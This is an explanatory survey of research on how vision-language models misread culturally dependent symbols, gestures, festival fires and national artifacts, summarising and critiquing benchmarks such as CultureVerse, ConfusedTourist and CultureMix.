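# How vision-language models misread symbols, artifacts and gestures whose meaning depends on country

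## How can one picture mean different things in different countries, and what counts as misreading it?

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. They often name the thing in a picture correctly but get its meaning wrong, because people in different countries attach different meanings to the same thing. Cultural misreading here means giving a picture a meaning that people in the relevant country would not give it, or missing the meaning that they would.

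*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. A model may identify an eagle as merely a bird and overlook its role as a national emblem of the United States. It may treat the lotus as only a plant, although in Indian culture it symbolizes purity and spiritual enlightenment. The "OK" hand sign, a ring of thumb and index finger with the other fingers extended, is friendly in North America but offensive in Brazil and Turkey, so a model that takes it as friendly everywhere will sometimes be badly wrong. The paper's introduction presents these cases as illustrations and does not report which model made the mistakes or how often.

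The examples also differ in what goes wrong. "A bird" is a true answer to the question of what an eagle is, though incomplete for someone who wants to know the species. It becomes a misreading only when the question or the setting calls for the emblem, such as when the eagle is on a government seal. The model must then also work out which country the emblem belongs to, since Germany, Poland and Mexico also have eagles on their coats of arms. The answer "this means all is well" for the "OK" sign is false for a viewer in Turkey, and a traveller could act on it.

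So a misreading is always relative to some country, which most of this research uses as a proxy for culture. The user may name the country, or the picture may indicate it. If neither does, the model will usually still offer a meaning, which is its default reading.

### What a picture shows and what it stands for

Semiotics, the study of signs, has long separated what an image literally shows from the associations that viewers bring to it. The French critic Roland Barthes called these denotation and connotation. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) starts from his distinction and applies semiotics to AI. One example is a pasta advertisement that shows tomatoes, a net bag and the Italian colours. Together these signify "Italianicity" to viewers with the necessary knowledge, while other viewers see only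 groceries.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to the things they stand for. An icon resembles its object, an index has a causal connection with it, and a symbol depends on convention. A photograph of an eagle is an icon because it looks like an eagle, and also an index because light from a real bird produced it. The eagle stands for the United States only by convention, which a viewer has to have learned. Yadav and colleagues make the same point with the "OK" sign. A photograph of it resembles the gesture and records a real hand position, but the gesture means "perfect" in American culture and is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

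The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that the link between a sign's form and its meaning is arbitrary, which is slightly too strong for gestures, since their shape can resemble what they mean. In Japan the ring of thumb and finger stands for money, and it looks like a coin. In France it can mean "worthless", and it looks like a zero. The resemblance makes each meaning easy to remember, but a viewer cannot tell from the hand alone which one applies.

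A third scheme, from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, has three levels. A viewer first describes the basic visual elements (a pink flower on water), then recognises a culturally familiar symbol (the lotus as a sign of purity), and finally interprets the worldview and history behind it. Yadav and colleagues looked at 35 recent papers on images and culture and complain that the datasets often go no further than naming things. Their example is a photograph of a rice cake from CVQA, a widely used set of questions about culturally specific pictures. The questions cover the cake's name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it, but not whether it has religious significance or who typically prepares or eats it. A model that scores well on such questions can probably name a rice cake, but may not know what it means to people.

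### Gestures with a message of their own

Only some hand movements have a meaning that one could look up. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, whose 1969 classification Yadav and colleagues adopt, called these emblems. An emblem, or emblematic gesture, such as thumbs up, has a fixed message and works with or without words. Ekman and Friesen distinguished emblems from illustrators, which illustrate what a person is saying. (They also described regulators, such as a nod that keeps a conversation going, and adaptors, such as scratching one's hair.) The distinction matters when testing a model with photographs, because without speech an illustrator loses most of its sense, while an emblem keeps its message.

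David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang compared emblems across cultures in a study for the *Journal of Nonverbal Behavior* in 2013. They gave participants from all over the world a list of verbal messages and asked for the gestures that went with them, according to Humintell's *Cultural Gestures and Verbal Cues*; Humintell is the company where Matsumoto directs research. The company's summary of the findings, Humintell's *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), lists three sorts of difference:

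- The same message can take different forms. People in every region had insults, but not the same ones.
- The same form can have different meanings. The ring can mean "A-OK", "money" or a variety of other things.
- Some messages have an emblem in one region only. An emblem for "apology" turned up only in South Asia, one for "hunger" only in East Asia, and one for "the day after tomorrow" only in the Middle East.

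Gestures shared across cultures tended to carry more basic messages than those that varied. A default reading is most dangerous when one gesture has several meanings, because the model already has an answer and nothing in the picture looks unfamiliar. When an emblem exists in only one region, the model is more likely to have no answer or to mistake the gesture for a meaningless movement.

Small details of a gesture can also change its meaning. According to a guide to gestures in the Arab world in GulfLINK (1996), an online collection of US military documents, the "OK" sign can mean "perfect" if the speaker holds it still at chest height while talking about something good. If the speaker shakes it at another person, it symbolises the evil eye and may accompany a curse. A single photograph does not record the shaking, so some questions about gestures cannot be answered with certainty from one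 still image, however well the model was trained.

People make these mistakes too, and the standard examples involve two American politicians. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Richard Nixon offended local audiences in South America with a double "OK" sign, and how George H. W. Bush did so in Australia with a V sign, palm facing inward. Nixon made his gesture in the 1950s, while he was vice president. Bush made his as president, during a two-day visit at the start of 1992, when Australian farmers were demonstrating in Canberra against US farm subsidies (European Stars and Stripes, 1992).

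Nixon's gesture had the same form as in the United States but a different meaning in Brazil. Bush's error was the direction of his palm. The V sign means victory or peace when the palm faces outward, but when it faces inward the sign is an insult in Britain, Australia and a few other countries. Most Americans would hardly notice the difference. To interpret Nixon's gesture correctly, an observer needs to know what the sign means in Brazil, while interpreting Bush's requires both knowing the Australian convention and seeing which way the palm faces.

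### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Most vision-language models with a published design have three parts. The first, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a long list of numbers that captures what the square contains and how it relates to the squares around it. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 lists. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on a very large collection of captioned images, so that the numbers for a picture end up close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions.

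A connecting layer then converts the lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model is a network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It receives the converted picture along with the user's question and writes the answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Companies publish much less about their commercial models, and some developers now train all the parts together from the start, but this three-part description is good enough for thinking about where an error could arise.

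A model asked what the "OK" sign in a photograph means in Turkey can fail at several stages. The encoder may miss the ring or confuse it with a pinch. The connecting layer may pass on "a hand" but lose the position of the fingers. Even if all the visual information reaches the language model, it may never have learned the Turkish meaning, or may have seen the American one so much more often that it gives that one instead. All of these failures can produce the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data, which they describe as mostly everyday scenes with English text.

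A misreading can also appear in a picture that a text-to-image model produces from a written description. For instance, a user may ask for a person wishing someone luck in Vietnam and get an image of crossed fingers. Yerukola and colleagues report that this gesture can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, especially to women.

### Three tasks, and how researchers score them

Researchers measure cultural misreading with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. Liu and colleagues built one of the largest, CultureVerse, whose test portion has 31,382 questions on 11,085 cultural concepts from 188 countries and regions. Its questions come in three types, and these match three tasks that are worth keeping apart throughout. Applied to a photograph of the "OK" sign, the tasks look like this:

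| Task | Example question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the thing | Which gesture is this? | The "OK" sign, a ring of thumb and index finger |
| Stating its local meaning | What does it mean in Turkey? | An insult, possibly a homophobic one |
| Judging whether it is fitting | Can I use it in an advertisement for Turkey? | No, choose another gesture |

CultureVerse has three types of question. Recognition questions take forms such as "What dish is in the image?" Cultural knowledge questions test meaning. For these, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each concept's history, characteristics and significance, and then a question that does not name the concept. The model being tested must therefore recognise the concept in the image before it can apply any knowledge about it. This makes the test realistic, but a wrong answer does not show which of the two steps failed. Scene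 reasoning questions describe a situation around the picture and ask for an appropriate choice.

Yerukola and colleagues test more directly whether a model can judge if a gesture is appropriate. For example, they show it a picture of crossed fingers and ask, "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" In another version they ask how offensive a gesture is in a given country, and in a third they add a setting, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community gathering. A model that advises against every unfamiliar gesture will often be right about the offensive ones without knowing what any of them means.

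For recognition and meaning, researchers mostly report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Where the questions are multiple choice, the score for blind guessing is the proper point of comparison: 25% if there are four options. Accuracy works less well for offensiveness, because it mixes two errors with different costs. Yerukola and colleagues therefore let the model choose between "hateful", "offensive", "rude" and "not offensive", merge the first three labels into one, and report two figures:

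- recall = offensive cases that the model marks as offensive ÷ all offensive cases
- specificity = inoffensive cases that the model leaves unmarked ÷ all inoffensive cases

Suppose a test has 200 pairs of a gesture and a country, 120 of them offensive and 80 harmless. A model marks 108 of the offensive pairs as offensive, but also 48 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 108/120, or 90%, but its specificity is only 32/80, or 40%, and its accuracy is 70%. A program that marks every pair as offensive would have a recall of 100%, a specificity of zero and an accuracy of 60%. High recall with low specificity indicates over-flagging, which means often marking harmless things as offensive. An over-flagging model rarely misses an insult, but its warnings give the user very little information, and it will flag friendly gestures in countries where they offend nobody.

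Researchers often try to correct these faults by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This adjusts the numbers inside the network so that its answers move closer to the desired ones. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the nearly 200,000 questions in the training portion of CultureVerse and named them CultureVLM. A model could do well after such training just by remembering the pictures, so they collected five images for each concept, trained on four and kept the fifth for the test.

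## Do models know what emblems, sacred flowers and festival fires stand for?

The broadest evidence comes from CultureVerse, Liu and colleagues' test. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, answered about nine in ten questions correctly. However, many of the questions are about what a thing is, who made it or what goes with it, rather than what it stands for. There is far less evidence on symbols with several meanings: one small study of fires, a few documents on image safety that mention the swastika, and almost nothing on the lotus or national emblems.

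### How Liu and colleagues built CultureVerse

The test starts from 15 categories of things that people can photograph, such as food, festivals, plants, landmarks and historical figures. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract famous examples from Wikipedia articles, up to ten per article. They kept an example only if it appeared at least twice in the articles for its country, and had GPT-4o discard examples that were too abstract, such as "Imperial Cuisine", or too widespread, such as "Steak". The pictures came from Google Images, and GPT-4o wrote the questions.

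Ten annotators then checked the test portion, with two labelling each item and a third verifying it. They judged the answer key correct for 98.6% of recognition questions, 96.5% of knowledge questions and 93.2% of scene questions, and Liu and colleagues removed the faulty ones. The checks make gross errors rare, but the choice of what to ask about still depends on Wikipedia and GPT-4o. GPT-4o may also have ranked first partly because it wrote the questions.

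One filter used GPT-4o to judge whether a concept was very famous within its country and "not commonly seen in other parts of the world". Peking duck passes this filter, but duck doesn't. The rule makes sense for a test that needs one right answer per question, but it would probably exclude an eagle or a lotus, because both appear in many countries. The remaining concepts mostly belong to one country, so a model can score well without choosing between two meanings of the same thing. None of the 15 categories is for national emblems or gestures.

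The sample questions show what the scores measure. Of the three questions about a photograph of Peking opera, only the scene question is about meaning, as it asks what the face paint and costume might symbolise. The recognition question offers four kinds of Chinese opera, and the knowledge question asks which instrument traditionally accompanies the performance (the jinghu, a small fiddle). The knowledge question about Florence Cathedral is historical and asks who engineered the dome. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) criticises cultural benchmarks, including CultureVerse, for the same focus on naming things that Yadav and colleagues complained of.

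*VULCA-Bench* (2026) separates cultural symbolism from other parts of interpreting art. It has 7,410 image-critique pairs covering art from eight traditions, and it divides interpretation into five layers: visual perception, technique, cultural symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. This lets researchers spot a model that describes the brushwork well but misses the symbol.

### Scores by task and by region

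Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, 14 of them open models that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the 16 answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Recognition | Knowledge | Scene | Americas | Europe | Oceania | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
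| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 71.9 | 73.7 | 87.9 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 72.7 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.2 | 48.1 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 53.8 | 55.6 |

All 16 models did better on scene questions than on recognition, by 2 to 36 percentage points, even though scene questions seem harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that the description of the situation helps the model connect the image with its cultural background.

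GPT-4o's 96% on scene questions may reflect easier answer options. The Peking opera question offers four things the costume might symbolise: the character's age and wisdom, the character's social status and role, the weather in the story, or the importance of technology in the narrative. Someone who had never heard of Peking opera could rule out the last two and would probably choose correctly between the others. To answer the recognition question, the same person would have to tell Peking opera from three other Chinese operas. Liu and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning on knowledge and scene questions but not on recognition questions. A run without the pictures would show how much of the scene score comes from the wording alone. Until then, the score is weak evidence that GPT-4o understands what things mean.

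Models seem to have trouble with recognition outside this test too. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), several models scored above 70% at describing cultural concepts in words, but all of them did much worse at identifying the same concepts in pictures.

Fourteen of the 16 models scored highest on the Americas, while the other two, Phi-3-Vision and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, did best on Oceania. Nine models scored lowest on Africa and the other seven on Asia. Liu and colleagues attribute these regional gaps mainly to the dominance of English-language data from richer countries. Fine-tuning on the team's own data narrows the gaps.

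The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 9.5 points higher on its best region than on its worst, while the difference for GPT-4o was only 2.2 points. GPT-4o also did slightly better on Asia than on Oceania, which does not fit a simple ranking of Western over non-Western regions. Liu and colleagues also merged North and South America into a single "Americas" category, so the top score covers Latin America as well as the United States.

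### Festival fires and three kinds of error

A multiple-choice score doesn't show what a model would have answered without the options. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) let models answer in their own words. They collected 77 photographs of fires: 30 from five Western festivals, 37 from three non-Western traditions, and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires and burning buildings. Fire is a useful test because it can be part of a celebration, a religious rite or a disaster, and crowds around flames at night look much alike everywhere.

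The nine models were GPT-4o, four of Anthropic's Claude models, and two sizes each of Cohere's Aya Vision and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. All were told to "identify the cultural event or tradition shown in this image" and to give a specific name and a general category. For the ten emergencies, this instruction wrongly assumes that the image shows a cultural event or tradition. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose this wording as a worst case that resembles how people really ask, and they acknowledge that a neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" might give different results. Two evaluators independently analysed the answers and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

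The wrong answers fall into three groups. One is vague labels, which are true but too general to convey the meaning. For a picture of the torch festival of the Yi people in south-western China, called Huobajie in Chinese, Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave "Bonfire festival" and pointed to the large fire and the crowd. The user learns only what is already visible, as when an eagle on a seal is labelled "a bird".

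In a substitution, the model names a more famous event instead. When uncertain, the smaller Qwen model tended to fall back on Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire night on 5 November, or Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. These default readings are worse for the user than a vague label, because a specific name gives no hint that the model was guessing.

Vision-language models sometimes mistake a dangerous fire for a celebration. Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled a wildfire "Guy Fawkes Night" and explained that the event appeared to be a public gathering. Yu and colleagues list such errors for five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mistook an emergency for Las Fallas, the Valencian festival at which people burn huge painted figures. Judging by the accuracy figures, ten of the 90 answers on emergencies were wrong, so at most 11% mistook an emergency for a celebration, and the models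 had been given an instruction that encouraged this error. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all ten emergencies right.

The next table shows accuracy in percent, rounded. The last column is the plain average over all nine models.

| Event | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 100 | 100 | 80 | 84 |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 64 |
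| Guy Fawkes Night (Britain) | 33 | 100 | 0 | 41 |
| Lewes Bonfire (England) | 70 | 20 | 20 | 31 |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 43 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 7 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Yi torch festival (China) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergencies | 100 | 90 | 70 | 89 |

GPT-4o recognised every picture of Burning Man and none of the Yi torch festival. But in one of the paper's example answers, GPT-4o correctly names the torch festival and mentions clothing that resembles Yi dress. If that picture was in the test, the example contradicts the reported score, because a single correct answer would have raised it above zero. Yu and colleagues label these examples "illustrative", so they may come from outside the scored run. The scoring may also have been too strict, for instance if the key expected "Huobajie" and a model answered "Torch Festival". A zero for all nine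 models could result from either strict scoring or real ignorance, so it is weak evidence that they don't know the festival.

The scores also measure only whether a model names the right event, not whether it can explain why people at Burning Man burn the figure.

### Western bias, or fame?

Yu and colleagues see a bias towards Western events that are prominent on the internet. Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, being Western and being prominent online. The top four events in the table are all Western, which supports the first. But models averaged only 2% on Samhuinn, an Edinburgh festival that marks the Celtic new year, and none scored above 10%. The average for Inti Raymi, the Inca festival of the sun in Cusco, was 21%. This gap suggests that being Western is not enough for models to do well on an event.

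GPT-4o also did better on Inti Raymi (43%) than on Guy Fawkes Night (33%), but this comparison is very weak. The scores are multiples of a third for Guy Fawkes Night and of a seventh for Inti Raymi, which suggests three and seven pictures. If so, one more correct answer on Guy Fawkes Night would have reversed the order. The Samhuinn result is more reliable, because it seems to rest on ten pictures and holds for all nine models.

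The categories also overlap. The Lewes Bonfire is a celebration of Guy Fawkes Night in a Sussex town known for it. A model that answers "Guy Fawkes Night" for a picture from Lewes is right in substance, even if the answer key lists the more specific name.

A festival's fame on the web explains the ranking better than whether the festival is Western, but Yu and colleagues did not measure fame, which they could have done by counting captioned pictures of each festival. How a festival looks probably matters too. Las Fallas has giant figures and Inti Raymi has Inca costumes, while a bonfire with people around it could be almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues presented the study at a workshop in November 2025 and describe it as a diagnostic for a single symbol rather than a comprehensive benchmark, and 77 pictures could not support much more than that.

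Differences in how well known the concepts are may also help explain why the two studies' results differ. GPT-4o scored 90% on Asia in CultureVerse, but 5% on Sadeh, an Iranian midwinter fire festival, and 0% on the Yi torch festival. For the test portion of CultureVerse, Liu and colleagues picked the more common concepts and asked the model to choose among four options. Yu and colleagues asked it to name less famous events without giving it options. A model can do well on the first task and poorly on the second, so a high CultureVerse score is weak evidence that it can recognize traditions that are seldom photographed or written about in English.

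### The lotus: several meanings in one country

In both studies, each picture has one right answer. The lotus is harder because it stands for several things in India alone. It is the national flower and is sacred to Hindus, who depict Lakshmi, the goddess of prosperity, sitting or standing on one. For Buddhists, it represents purity and awakening because it rises clean from muddy water. It is also the election symbol of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, and appears beside its candidates' names on voting machines.

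When a user sends a photograph of a lotus and asks what it means in India, the right answer depends on where the lotus appears. If it is growing in a pond, the user may want to know the species, and a remark about purity is optional. If it is under Lakshmi's feet in a painting, the answer is its religious meaning. If it is painted on a wall next to a candidate's name, it is a party's election symbol, and an answer about spiritual enlightenment would be a misreading, even though it is true of the lotus in general.

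Naming the country often settles the meaning of the "OK" sign, but it does not help here because all of these meanings of the lotus are Indian. The model has to work out the flower's role from its surroundings, such as party colours, a deity or a government letterhead. It could also make the opposite mistake and read a temple offering as party politics. In Vietnam, where people also widely regard the lotus as their national flower, it has the Buddhist meaning but not the party one.

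Liu and colleagues report no score for the lotus. A proper test would need pictures of the same flower in different roles, but CultureVerse has only one test picture per concept.

### The swastika: sacred sign and hate sign

The swastika is a sign of good fortune for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and it is thousands of years older than the Nazi party. Indian families draw it on thresholds and print it on wedding invitations, and Japanese maps use it to mark Buddhist temples. The Nazi party adopted it as its emblem in 1920, and most people in Europe and North America now associate it first with the Nazis.

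A swastika's design gives some clues to its meaning. The one on the Nazi flag is black, tilted by 45 degrees and set in a white disc on red, while Hindu swastikas usually stand upright and often have a dot in each quarter. These clues are not reliable, because neo-Nazis also draw upright swastikas. The direction doesn't settle it either, since the Hindu form usually turns the same way as the Nazi one. As with the lotus, a viewer has to look at the surroundings to be sure.

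*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that checks pictures against a written policy. Under "Hate", the policy lists the swastika together with the Confederate flag, SS runes and the Celtic cross, which is also a common shape for Christian gravestones. It has no exception for religious use. Arguably it does not need one, because it lists the swastika as an example of images "expressing or promoting hate based on identity", and a swastika on a temple door does neither, but the model has to infer this itself. The paper does spell out exceptions for adult content, which excludes pictures of sumo wrestlers and artworks with naked figures.

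Xu and colleagues took their training pictures from a large web collection and kept one as harmful only if four vision-language models all classified it as matching the definition. This removes errors that only one model makes. But if all four misclassify a temple swastika as a hate symbol, the picture stays in the training set with the wrong label, and a filter trained on it can learn the same mistake.

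In *SoUnD Framework*, a Google Research guide to checking how training data represent people, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) name swastikas as imagery that can go undetected in datasets. They add that the offensiveness of imagery often depends on cultural context, which any action should take into account. At the time, they knew of no reliable automated method for finding hateful symbols.

The limited evidence concerns hate symbols that models missed. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, a September 2023 safety report on the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, describes a picture of the Templar Cross. The model gave the cross's historic meaning but missed its adoption by hate groups in the United States. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) found that moderation classifiers detected, on average, only about 30% of openly displayed hate symbols.

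Some evidence covers recall, but no published test seems to measure how often filters make the opposite mistake and flag a religious swastika, such as one on a temple door or wedding invitation.

### National emblems

There also seems to be no published test that shows models an eagle on a seal, a coin or a passport and asks which country it stands for. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi et al., 2026) comes closest. It is a general benchmark in English and Arabic, and its 106 types of multiple-choice question include some on recognising flags and religious symbols. Models scored 57% to 83% on flags and 82% to 96% on religious symbols. The lower flag scores are a little surprising, since each flag has a fixed design and belongs to one country. Part of the reason may be that every question has one deliberately tempting wrong option, and many flags look alike. The paper tested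 mostly small open models, so the strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses a different flag test. It adds or removes a star or a stripe on 20 well-known national flags and asks models to count the stars or stripes. A model that reports the usual number is relying on its memory of the flag rather than the picture. Both tests deal with what a flag looks like, and neither includes emblems such as the eagle, which several countries share.

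## Do models read an artifact itself, or the cues around it and the type it belongs to?

A lotus or a swastika often gets its meaning from its surroundings, so a model needs them to read it correctly. But the surroundings of a dish, a garment or a musical instrument can mislead. Adobo on a table in São Paulo is still a Philippine dish, and a model that takes it for Brazilian will probably explain it wrongly too. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models often follow the surroundings in such cases. There is weaker evidence that models also replace the particular object in front of them with a typical one of its kind.

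### A foreign flag in the corner

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfusedTourist, a test built from 243 items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 traditional garments and 24 musical instruments. The team chose these categories because each item, unlike a festival, can usually be represented by a single clear object.

Each item has a partner from the same category but another country, and the partner's country supplies the misleading cue. The team chose partners in two ways. The first takes the hard partner from the nearest country and the easy one from the farthest. The second uses written descriptions of the items, with the most similar item as the hard partner and the least similar as the easy one. Sushi is a hard partner for lemper, an Indonesian snack, because both are rice-based and often come wrapped in a leaf or seaweed.

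The team then added the flag of the partner's country, one of its landmarks, or both. In the pasted version, the flag sits in the top right corner and the landmark in the bottom left, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the blended version, Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redraws the item as if it were in the partner's country, with the flag or landmark as part of the scene. With the 243 originals, this makes 5,451 images.

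The models had to give the item's original name and its country of origin, so the correct answer doesn't depend on where the photograph was taken. Irawan and colleagues report accuracy and the distraction likelihood, which is the share of wrong country answers that name the planted country.

They tested 14 model settings from 2025, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives results for seven of them, with the partner chosen by distance. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the model named the right country. The last shows the distraction likelihood for a pasted flag from the nearest country.

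| Model | Original picture | Pasted flag, farthest country | Pasted flag, nearest country | Blended flag, nearest country | Wrong answers that name the planted country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 37.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 24.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 31.3 | 19.4 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 24.2 | 85.4 |
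| Qwen3-VL 30B | 52.3 | 34.6 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.9 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 94.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.5 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 63.1 |

Pasting a flag into the picture lowered the models' average accuracy by up to 18.4%, and pasting in a landmark lowered it by up to 6.9%. Adding both lowered accuracy by no more than the sum of the two separate losses. Some models lost far more than the average. For example, Qwen3-VL 8B named the right country for 45% of the original pictures, but for only 8% after a neighbouring country's flag was pasted in the corner.

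The stronger models seem to be swayed more by a flag when it is plausible. A flag from the other side of the world lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about two percentage points each, while one from the nearest country roughly halved Gemini's score. The small Qwen model followed almost any flag.

In ordinary photographs, a Malaysian flag next to a dish is decent evidence that the dish is Malaysian, and a person who had never seen the dish would probably use it too. But the models had often recognised the item without the flag, and adding it changed their answers. The flag also changed what they called the item, which it should not affect. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 66% of the items correctly in the original pictures and 47% with a neighbouring country's flag pasted in.

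The distraction likelihood needs a correction that the paper does not make. Models already confuse neighbouring countries, so some wrong answers would have named the planted country even without its flag. The pasted landmarks barely lowered accuracy, so they give a rough idea of how many such answers to expect. When the planted country was the nearest one, GPT-5 named it in about 14% of all its answers with a landmark and in about 38% with a flag. The flag therefore probably accounts for about 24 percentage points.

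### Why blended images do more damage

Blended images lowered accuracy by 17.34% on average and pasted ones by 8.43%. Irawan and colleagues conclude that blended cues mislead the model more. They may be right, because the foreign country fills the background instead of a small corner. But the generator also redraws the item and may lose details that a model needs. A pasted landmark from the farthest country lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.3 points, while a blended one lowered it by 13.6. Better integration alone seems unlikely to make an implausible landmark so much more harmful.

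The team's quality check does not settle this. The team rated 130 blended images at an average of 4.49 out of 5, but the scale mostly measures how natural the added flag or landmark looks. A blended image with a neutral background would have distinguished between the two explanations. Until someone runs that control, the pasted images are the better evidence that a cue alone can mislead a model.

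### Where the model looks

Irawan and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it writes each word. They made attention heatmaps for Qwen3-VL 30B, whose errors were less random than those of the InternVL models. In one example, the picture showed adobo with a Brazilian flag, and the model gave the flag much more weight than the food.

Much of this attention to the picture came from a few words in the prompt, especially geographical terms and the standard system text around the question. When the team removed these words and told the model to judge by the object, not the cues around it, attention often moved back to the object. Some answers improved, but others did not, and in one clothing example the new prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The heatmaps are consistent with the flag drawing attention away from the object,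 but they cover only selected examples, and high attention to a flag does not prove that the flag caused the answer.

A Gemini model's written reasoning also suggests this. It first placed one embroidered garment in West or Central Africa, then favoured the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. It sometimes dismissed a landmark as unrelated to the object. When the flag and landmark matched, the model treated this as confirmation. With a Romanian flag in front of the parliament building in Bucharest, for example, it expressed certainty that a blouse was Romanian.

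Pasting in the neighbour's flag lowered GPT-5's score by 17 points at high reasoning effort and by 28 at minimal effort, although the two settings had scored almost the same on the original pictures. This suggests that more reasoning made GPT-5 more resistant to the flag, whereas according to the paper it does not make models significantly more resistant.

Some wrong answers follow no cue in the picture. When GPT-5 was wrong without naming the planted country, it most often named India (9.1%), China (6.7%) or Japan (3.0%). India and China were also among the three most common answers of this kind for every other model. These are default readings, like those in Yu and colleagues' study of festival fires. The defaults here are Asian countries, which does not fit a simple Western bias. GPT-5 had beaten the best published scores on two older cultural tests, yet its losses were also larger in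 Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than in Southeast Asia.

### Food in the wrong street

Flags are an artificial cue, since few people photograph food next to one. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary surroundings. Its test, CultureMix, has about 23,000 generated images of 247 foods from 30 countries. Each food appears alone on a white background, beside another food, in front of a street or landmark, and with both a second food and a street or landmark. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to name the food and the country it is most closely associated with.

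Added backgrounds reduced accuracy more than added foods did, by up to 14 percentage points when models had to name the country. On average, 15% of all answers changed to the country of the added food or background, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5 but followed the surroundings more often, so knowing more about food does not by itself prevent these errors. Answers changed more easily for foods a model was unsure about, but they also changed for some foods it had named consistently.

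Kim and colleagues ran a kind of control that ConfusedTourist lacks. They replaced the foreign food or scene with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear, and tested Gemini again. Gemini generally did at least as well with these objects as with the foreign foods and scenes, so clutter alone does not explain the errors. The team also collected 100 real photographs of foods side by side. Models did best when the foods came from the same culture, worse when they saw a single food cropped from the photograph, and worst when the foods came from different cultures. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from generated pictures, but the team did not use real photographs to test backgrounds, which had the larger effect.

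The two studies differ on whether cues from nearby or distant countries do more harm. In ConfusedTourist, a flag from the nearest country did the most harm, while in CultureMix accuracy was lowest when the cue came from another continent. One possible reason is that a flag identifies a country exactly, whereas a street only suggests a region. For a Thai dish, a street elsewhere in Asia suggests roughly the right part of the world, while a Cambodian flag suggests a plausible wrong answer. Results for the blended landmarks in ConfusedTourist, which most closely resemble the backgrounds in CultureMix, give this explanation some support. For several models, landmarks from the nearest country did only slightly more harm than those from the farthest, and for a few they did no more harm.

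### Naming the country and missing the object

A model can also identify the country correctly but fail to identify the item. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* (2026) has 100 generated images from 25 Indian categories, including food, textiles, music and monuments. Four small open models, with about one to four billion parameters each, named India as the country in 84% to 99.9% of cases on average, but named the item in only 45% to 84%. They often failed on classical instruments such as the veena and the tabla, on the dance form kathak, and even on well-known food and drink such as butter chicken and lassi.

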